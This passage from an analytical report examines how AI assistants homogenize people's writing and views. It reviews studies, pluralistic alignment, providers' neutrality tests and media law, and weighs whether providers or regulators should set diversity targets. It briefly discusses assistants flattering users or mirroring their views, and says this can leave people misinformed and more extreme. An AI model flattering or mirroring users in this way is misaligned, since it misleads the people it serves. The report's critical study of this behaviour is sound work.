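The models also overused the most common human routines. About 49% of the human mathematics problems required calculation, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Less than 1% of the models' problems involved analysing someone's reasoning, and less than 1% involved connecting two representations, such as an equation and a graph. On essays, 73% of the models' comments were requests for mechanical fixes, compared with 48% of the teachers' comments.

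Tan and colleagues then tried verbalized sampling and a prompt that asked for 20 responses representing "diverse instructional values". For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, these prompts reduced similarity by 34% in wording and 28% in embeddings. They report that the two models' materials were still 66% more similar than the human ones in wording and 27% more similar in embeddings, but their table shows that those figures are averages for all six models. The remaining gaps for these two models alone were about 27% in wording and 18% in embeddings.

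Closing the gap in these scores did not restore the range of tasks. With the "diverse instructional values" prompt, Gemini's mathematics problems had almost the same wording score as the human ones once names and numbers were hidden (0.600 against 0.602). But across the models, diversity prompts reduced the share of calculation problems only to 64%, and problems about analysing reasoning or connecting representations remained about as rare as before. Much of the added variety came from new numbers and vocabulary.

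Further training on human examples did even less to broaden the tasks. The researchers trained two small models, either to imitate the human materials or to prefer them to the models' own. Afterwards, 96% of the acceptable mathematics problems still required students to calculate something or construct something, such as a graph. Quality also fell. Only 76% of one model's problems were solvable after preference training, and after imitation training only 75% of comments met the standards for accuracy or relevance.

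The human problems all came from one highly regarded curriculum, so the gap might be smaller for other textbooks. Teachers might also choose the unusual problems from a list of 20, but the study did not include teachers using the models. The prompts also did not name the missing kinds of task. Asking for a problem in which students find the mistake in someone's reasoning might work better, in line with Jain and colleagues' approach.

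### A range of views or the user's own

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three ways an assistant can offer variety on contested questions. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable model follows a chosen perspective, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a target population would.

Suppose 60% of people in a country hold one view on a tax, 30% hold a second view and 10% hold a third, and all three views are reasonable. The table is based on the assumption that users of the steerable model choose their own view.

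| Form of pluralism | Each user gets | Chance that two users get the same answer | Chance of hearing only one's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three views | 100% | 0% |
| Steerable | The view they chose | 46% | 100% |
| Distributional | One view, drawn at random in these proportions | 46% | 46% |

The Overton model gives everyone the same balanced answer, much like the shared reading list in the earlier examples, though users may still take different points from that answer. The distributional model varies answers across users, but someone who asks for advice could get a rare view without knowing that it is rare. This model seems better suited to simulating a survey than to giving advice.

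*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to build an Overton model. An earlier system queries separate models for different communities and uses another model to summarize their answers. The newer method trains one small model to present several perspectives. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can compare distributional models' answers with opinion surveys.

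That paper classes personalization as a form of steerable pluralism because it steers a model towards one user's values. Personalization can keep answers different across a population by reflecting the differences people already have. If opponents of a tax get arguments against it and supporters get arguments for it, both positions survive, but neither group sees the other's arguments. Someone who wanted help thinking about the tax may get only a better-written version of what they already believed.

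This drawback depends on what the assistant personalizes. It could learn that someone likes short sentences and examples from gardening, and still give them the full range of views on the tax. That would help preserve differences in style without tailoring the conclusions. It would do less to preserve differences of opinion, since everyone would get the same balanced account. None of the experiments described here compared personalizing the style of an answer with personalizing the views it presents.

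### Effects on people's own writing

Giving people two assistants may limit convergence. In an experiment from *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, 247 people wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some wrote alone, some had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and others had both, with a different role for each assistant. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

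| | No assistant | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of ideas across writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in essay quality, on a scale from 1 to 5 | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The difference in similarity between one assistant and two narrowly missed statistical significance. If the second assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100. The difference in quality could also be due to chance. People with two assistants found the help less useful than people with one did, and more of them felt overwhelmed or confused. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the assistants' roles from the effect of using two companies' models. People also had only about five minutes for each essay.

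*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a tool that shows users what a model would usually write. It generates 12 answers to a prompt, maps where they cluster and finds phrases they share. The user can then move a slider to steer new answers away from that cluster. The tool penalizes the shared phrases, as well as words that a smaller model also favours, but blocks very unlikely words to keep the text readable.

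In automatic tests, the tool increased variety of meaning by 85% to 167%. Eleven of 16 participants were willing to use its strong setting for several tasks, while only three were willing to use ordinary answers. But the tool treats an answer as original if it is far from the model's usual answers, so two users could both get original answers that still resemble each other.

Rewards can also affect how people use an assistant. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) randomly assigned people to write with access to GPT-5 Mini or alone. They also offered bonuses either for the most original texts or for technical quality. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera.

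Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts. The effect was clearest for the pitches and not statistically significant for the stories. These writers kept using the assistant but copied less of its text word for word. Their work scored somewhat lower for technical quality and was still less varied than the work of people without AI. Competition may explain part of the effect, because people competed for the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus.

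The experiments also show why diversity scores for a model's answers can be a poor guide to how varied people's submitted texts are. Most people who had access to AI asked for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. People then made their final texts much more varied by editing and making further requests. A method that made the drafts more varied might therefore add less variety to the final texts than its scores suggest.

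Longer use could weaken this benefit from editing. Jo and Raghavan found that people with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts. They did not assign experience at random, so it may not be the cause. If it is, single-session experiments will underestimate how much people's writing converges.

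## Whether providers or regulators should set diversity targets

A diversity target is a level of variety that a system must reach, whether set by its provider or imposed by a regulator. So far, AI companies' public commitments are mostly about political neutrality, which is compatible with giving everyone the same answer. Targets set by providers make sense for open-ended requests with many good answers. For regulators, requiring providers to measure and disclose variety is safer than requiring a certain level of it, at least until the measures improve.

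### What a target could fix

A target could cover variety within each answer, differences between users' answers, the spread of cited sources, or the range of viewpoints that reach anyone. Improving one of these can make the others worse. Suppose many people ask an assistant how a city should reduce traffic. It suggests a congestion charge to 40% of them, more buses to 30%, cycle lanes to 20% and working from home to 10%, and each answer links to two websites about the idea it suggests. The provider then requires every answer to contain at least three ideas. It meets this target by giving everyone the three most common ideas, with all six links.

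| Possible target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variety within an answer (ideas each user sees) | 1 | 3 |
| Difference between users (chance that two get different answers) | 70% | 0% |
| Spread of sources (HHI of links, where lower means more spread out) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Range of viewpoints (ideas that reach anyone) | 4 | 3 |

Each answer is now three times as varied, but everyone gets the same answer, and nobody reads about working from home. A target for differences between users has the opposite weakness, because a provider could meet it by giving each person only one idea.

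A target also needs a benchmark. The obvious one is how much people's answers would differ without an assistant, but researchers have measured this for only a few kinds of task.

Someone must also decide which differences count. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and by default it wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening made the nurse a man, same-sex relationships became more common. A target for varied plots could miss this pattern. Rios-Sialer wants the people affected to choose which differences matter and how to score them. That is feasible for a single story-writing tool but much harder for a regulator that has to choose for every user and task.

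### What providers promise and measure

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built on five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open about its work, help people choose for themselves, and act with care. None of the five is about variety across users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not assume that people want a perspective just because they would like to hear it. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer.

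The new rules therefore let assistants personalize the style of an answer more freely than its views. Two users' drafts may come to sound different while their default accounts of a tax proposal stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance the Spec strikes.

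An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows in detail how a default of objectivity can work. On contested questions, the model was to give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention according to how widely accepted and well supported each one was. This is close to the participatory news recommender in *RADio*, which keeps the existing ratio between large and small parties. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the earlier and later versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

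In one example from the 2025 version, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. In the approved reply, the model pretends to flip a coin and gets "yes". With a real coin, about half of users would get each side. But Rios-Sialer cites research showing that aligned models are worse at randomness than their base versions, so nearly everyone might get the same side.

Anthropic comes closest to a commitment on homogenization. In its constitution for Claude, a statement of the values it wants the model to have, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid contributing to a "homogenization of views" because it talks to so many people. But the score Anthropic publicized before the 2026 US midterm elections was for political even-handedness. Testers give a model pairs of mirrored requests, such as to defend a Democratic policy in one essay and the Republican alternative in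 another, and check whether it handles both equally well.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports that three Claude models scored 99% on Anthropic's test. The site found no details of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used, who graded them or how large the margin of error was. In the site's own test, two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This test is too small to confirm a score of 99%, because even a model that passed all 36 pairs could have a true rate as low as about 90%.

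OpenAI has measured political bias with roughly 500 questions, some emotionally charged. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the company reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. One aim was to stop ChatGPT from acting as if it agreed with the user's framing.

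Google and Meta have made similar promises. Google has said its Gemini app should offer several perspectives on political topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model should be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Meta measured how often the model refused to discuss debated topics and whether it refused one side more often than the other.

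### Why neutrality is not diversity

An assistant can pass all of these tests by giving all its users the same balanced answer. If a thousand people ask whether taxes on the rich should rise and all get the same three balanced paragraphs, the assistant is even-handed, but its answers have no diversity. Abdulhai and colleagues found something similar in essays about money and happiness, where the heaviest users of an assistant were much more likely to stay neutral.

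Making an assistant more neutral can even remove differences between its users. As in the earlier example, an assistant that mirrors its users leaves their differences intact, while one that takes a middle position draws everyone towards it. Stopping an assistant from flattering people moves it away from mirroring and towards the middle position. Reducing flattery is still worthwhile, because flattery can leave people misinformed and more extreme, but a provider should not count it as a gain in diversity.

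Political tests also cover only a small part of what people use assistants for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Most of the evidence for homogenization concerns stories, metaphors and writing style, which political tests don't examine.

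Balance between two American parties also does not show that a model represents other cultures. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that a model may reflect the culture of the particular groups who write its principles. The study asked Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey, both directly and as requests for advice, to compare its answers with data from 90 countries. Providers could run a similar test to check whether their models' default answers suit some countries better than others, but it would not show whether two people in the same country get different answers.

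OpenAI also promises "intellectual freedom", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as the principle that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. This lets someone who knows that an unusual view exists ask about it. But it doesn't help people who have never heard of the view, whom a narrow default affects most.

### Targets inside companies

One reason for developers to set an internal target is that training often makes common answers more common, and this loss of variety doesn't show up in user ratings. Before each release, a developer could ask the model the same few hundred open-ended questions 50 times each and measure the share of answers to each question that contain the most common idea. If that share had risen since the last release, the developer would have to fix the problem or justify the release.

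More variety need not mean much lower quality either. Lanchantin and colleagues' training method made the fictional people a model invented far more varied, with almost no change in quality scores. A company can also set different targets for stories, advice and factual questions, and it can drop a harmful target more quickly than a legislature could.

Developers can raise a diversity score without adding anything useful. In Tan and colleagues' study of teaching materials, Gemini's mathematics problems nearly matched human ones on diversity of wording but covered a much narrower range of tasks. A team with a target for wording diversity could meet it by changing the names and numbers in the problems. Counting kinds of task or idea is harder to game, though a team that knows the categories can still train its model to cover them.

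A single target for all requests could also make answers less accurate. Suppose a provider wants the average similarity between two users' answers to the same request to be no higher than 0.75. If 40% of requests have one right answer, and the answers to those have a similarity of 0.95, the answers to the other 60% can average no more than about 0.62. That is lower than the 0.657 that Davey and colleagues found between answers written by different people. To meet the target, the provider would have to make answers to open-ended requests differ more than people's own do, or vary the answers to factual requests, which would make some of them wrong.

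A target for the number of viewpoints in each answer could create false balance by giving weak ideas too much prominence. If an assistant must offer three views on whether vaccines cause autism, it has to include some that the evidence contradicts. If space is instead divided in proportion to support, a view held by 3% of experts would get nine words of a 300-word answer. That is too few to explain it, so the assistant must give it more than its share or leave it out. The 2025 Model Spec also warned against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view.

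A diversity target could conflict with what the user wants. The October 2026 Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what future society should choose. An assistant would come close to doing this if it withheld the best answer for a user to make society's ideas more varied. There is no conflict when people rate several answers equally highly, because the user loses nothing by getting one instead of another.

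These objections rule out a single score for every request, but not a narrower target. A provider could apply the target only to types of request for which people have judged the alternative answers equally good, and require the model to spread its answers among those alternatives. People should then check a sample for quality and real differences, rather than relying on the score used in training.

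### What media law requires

For decades, governments have tried to protect variety in the media. Most of their rules cover the supply of content or the treatment of media companies, so they apply poorly to AI assistants.

| Rule | What it requires | Reach to assistants in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU quota for streaming services | At least 30% European works in a catalogue, with prominence | None for text answers |
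| Canada's Online Streaming Act | Promotion of Canadian programmes | None for text answers |
| Germany's Interstate Media Treaty | Openness about ranking; no unfair treatment of journalism | Probably assistants that select and present news |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks; a recommender option without profiling | ChatGPT, with a deadline at the end of the month |
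| European Media Freedom Act | Notice to media outlets before very large platforms restrict their content | Not ChatGPT, which the EU classes as a search engine |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, transparency and safety duties | Yes, but no duty to give varied answers |

The European quota shows the limits of regulating supply. Services generally count titles, so a film that nobody watches counts as much as a hit. A streaming company could reach 30% by buying old, cheap films. The requirement to make European works prominent is meant to stop the company from hiding them, but it acts on what viewers are shown rather than what they watch. The same problem affects public bodies' own goals. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a score for reporting to the French culture ministry that rewards unfamiliar recommendations whether or not anyone clicks on them.

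Companies can meet a quota while concentrating attention on a few items. France requires many music radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, and some stations met this quota by repeating a few hits, since the rule did not require variety among the French songs. France therefore changed the law in 2016. If a station's ten most-played French-language songs now make up more than half of its French-language plays, the plays above half do not count towards the quota. An assistant with a quota for African novels could similarly meet it by recommending *Things Fall Apart* to everyone.

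Canada's 2023 law is meant to make Canadian programmes easier to discover on streaming services. The regulator can set conditions on how services present programmes but cannot require a specific algorithm, so companies can look for the least costly method. The law's definition of a programme excludes material that is mostly text, so it does not cover an assistant's written recommendations.

Germany instead regulates how services treat journalism. Large intermediaries must explain the main criteria they use to select and rank content. Those that strongly influence how visible news providers are also must not systematically disadvantage any of them without good reason. An assistant that searches the news and presents what it finds seems to fit the definition of an intermediary, while one that only rewrites a user's letter does not. Fair treatment of publishers doesn't guarantee variety for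 readers, though, because a service could apply the same criteria to every newspaper and still send all its users to the largest one.

### The EU rules that may reach assistants

The Digital Services Act is the most important of these laws for assistants. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 services under these rules. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, so it is too early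 to judge how the rules affect ChatGPT's answers.

The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's new duties under the Digital Services Act include assessing and reducing systemic risks. Harm to the freedom and pluralism of the media is one of these risks. Regulators could therefore ask whether ChatGPT sends most readers to a few news sites or draws its summaries from them. This provision would be harder to use against short stories that all sound alike, because they do not take an audience away from any media outlet.

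The search engine category also fits badly when an assistant writes a speech without searching for anything. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, examined how the Act applied to ChatGPT before the Commission's decision. The distinction between search engines and platforms matters because some protections for media outlets, including those in the Media Freedom Act, cover only very large platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision over the coming months.

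The Act also requires the largest services to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. This gives people control over their data, but it could make what they see more alike. Without information about its users, a recommender often recommends what is popular. In the Spotify experiment, listeners who were shown podcasts popular with their demographic group developed more similar habits than listeners who were shown personalized lists.

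It is unclear how far this requirement covers an assistant's ordinary answers, because the Act defines recommenders as systems that suggest or rank specific information. If it did cover them, the obvious way to comply would be to offer a mode that uses no memory or other personal data. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, people who share one assistant develop more similar styles than people with personalized ones. A rule that gives users a real choice can therefore reduce diversity between people.

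The EU's AI Act covers the models behind all the major assistants, but it does not set a level of variety for their output. It defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious harm to society as a whole. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, which was published to help companies comply, providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. A provider could add homogenization to its own list, but it would have little reason to do so.

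### Neutrality and free speech in the United States

The US federal government regulates AI neutrality through its purchasing. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes an order President Trump signed in July 2025 that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and required "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". The order lets companies show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. It also allows a model to express a political judgment when the user asks for one.

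The order does not require diversity and might reduce it. A model can comply while giving every civil servant the same answer. If several companies train their models to fit one government's idea of neutrality and sell the same models to the public, people who use different assistants could get more similar answers.

A law requiring private assistants to present a fixed range of views would face serious obstacles under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. The Court had accepted a comparable duty for broadcasters in 1969, mainly because there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Assistants have no equivalent limit, although few companies can afford to train a leading model.

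In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the US Supreme Court's majority rejected the idea that a state could regulate feeds to correct what it saw as an imbalance of views. The decision did not settle how the law treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, or text that a model writes. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. A company might still argue that choosing its model's values is an editorial decision. Users also have their own right to receive information.

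Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court than diversity targets, but courts can still block them. US courts often allow governments to require businesses to publish plain facts about their products. Yet in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring AI providers to report which political views a model leaves out would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than requiring them to report how often it repeats its most common metaphor, which looks more like a plain fact.

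### Whether the law should require an outcome

The best argument for regulation is that no single user or company has enough reason to prevent homogenization. Someone who accepts an assistant's usual answer gets a good paragraph, but everyone who might have benefited from a different idea loses out. Suppose more varied answers would cost a provider $1 million in revenue but be worth $3 million to society, spread evenly across all users of assistants. If the provider has 20% of those users, its own customers receive only $0.6 million of the benefit. Even if they paid the provider that full amount, it would still lose $0.4 million.

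A provider with half the users would give its customers $1.5 million of benefit, so it might act if they noticed and were willing to pay. But people rarely notice variety they can see only by comparing answers. Competition for originality could help in fields such as advertising, but nobody pays more for an everyday letter or school essay because it differs from a stranger's.

Regulation would also make companies act together. If one company gave up a little user satisfaction to make its assistant more varied, people could switch to a rival that didn't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. Rios-Sialer adds that the loss of variety falls first on minorities whose experiences are already rare in the training text, and who have little power as customers.

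A government that sets the required range of viewpoints must first decide which ones count. Suppose 60% of a country holds one view on a tax, 30% a second and 10% a third. If the regulator counts only views with at least 15% support, every assistant can leave out the third and still comply. If the regulator also requires balance among the listed views, all providers will move towards the same answer, even though the rule was meant to protect diversity.

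Officials could also use the list to favour their allies. The US order describes the bias it opposes as "woke", a word for ideas on one side of American politics, and a later administration could define neutrality to suit the other side. Companies have also changed such language without a law requiring it. In January 2025, OpenAI removed a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy document, though it still called objectivity a goal, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). A change in a legal definition would affect every assistant in the country, not just one company's products.

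The measures are not ready for legal thresholds either. Suppose a law treated two answers as duplicates if their embedding similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered a question with different ideas would score above that threshold. Companies could appeal against such errors, but they could also switch to an embedding method that gave lower scores. Specifying the method in law would prevent this, but would keep an outdated measure in use after better ones appeared.

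It is also unclear what harm the law would prevent. The evidence that writing has converged across whole societies is still uncertain, and there is hardly any evidence that opinions have. A regulator that required a fixed level of variety would impose definite burdens to prevent a loss it could not yet measure. Waiting also has a disadvantage, because nobody can go back later to record how people wrote before assistants were common.

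### Duties to measure, disclose and offer choice

Requiring companies to measure diversity would begin to fill this gap without telling them what their assistants should say. Regulators could require large providers to ask each new model a common set of open-ended questions and report how often its answers share the same idea, separately for each language and type of task. If 80% of 50 answers to one question share an idea, that estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Averaging over 200 such questions reduces the margin to about 1 point, so the test could detect fairly small changes between models.

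A score is hard to interpret if outsiders do not know how many questions a company used or who graded the answers, as the dispute over Anthropic's 99% shows. Providers should therefore publish their methods, along with their models' answers so that researchers can apply other measures to them. An independent auditor could keep some questions secret and change them regularly, because companies could otherwise train their models to vary their answers only on the published ones.

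Such tests cover only what a model produces when it has no information about the user. To find out what people do with the answers, researchers need records of real use. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from designated services, which will now include ChatGPT, to study systemic risks. But records alone can't separate the effect of an assistant from the habits of the people who choose it. Regulators could encourage providers to work with outside researchers on a staggered, randomized rollout like the one proposed earlier for studying writing, with safeguards for privacy.

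Offering users a choice is the easiest of these duties to meet, but its effect depends on how easy the choice is to make. When Braghieri and colleagues showed Facebook users a list of news outlets they could follow with one click, 71% made at least one change. A button beside each answer that offered a different approach might work similarly, but a setting buried in a menu probably would not. The button should give different users different alternatives, because otherwise everyone would share two responses instead of one.

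A provider can comply fully with all these duties and change nothing. Publishing scores might create some pressure, since journalists and business customers could compare models, but it would also turn the score into an unofficial target that providers would be just as tempted to game. An outcome target would at least force companies to act. It would be easier to justify if the measures agreed with people's judgments across many languages and tasks, if disclosed variety kept falling, and if studies linked that fall to a loss in what people wrote or thought.

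Governments don't have to wait for all of this when they buy assistants for their own services. A school authority, for example, already decides what kinds of mathematics problem its pupils should practise, so it could require that no more than, say, 60% of the problems an assistant writes ask only for calculation, compared with the 81% that Tan and colleagues found. It could also require that some of the rest ask pupils to analyse someone else's reasoning. Teachers could check the result by reading the problems. The target would address a recognized educational need without regulating political viewpoints, and it would bind only companies that wanted the contract.
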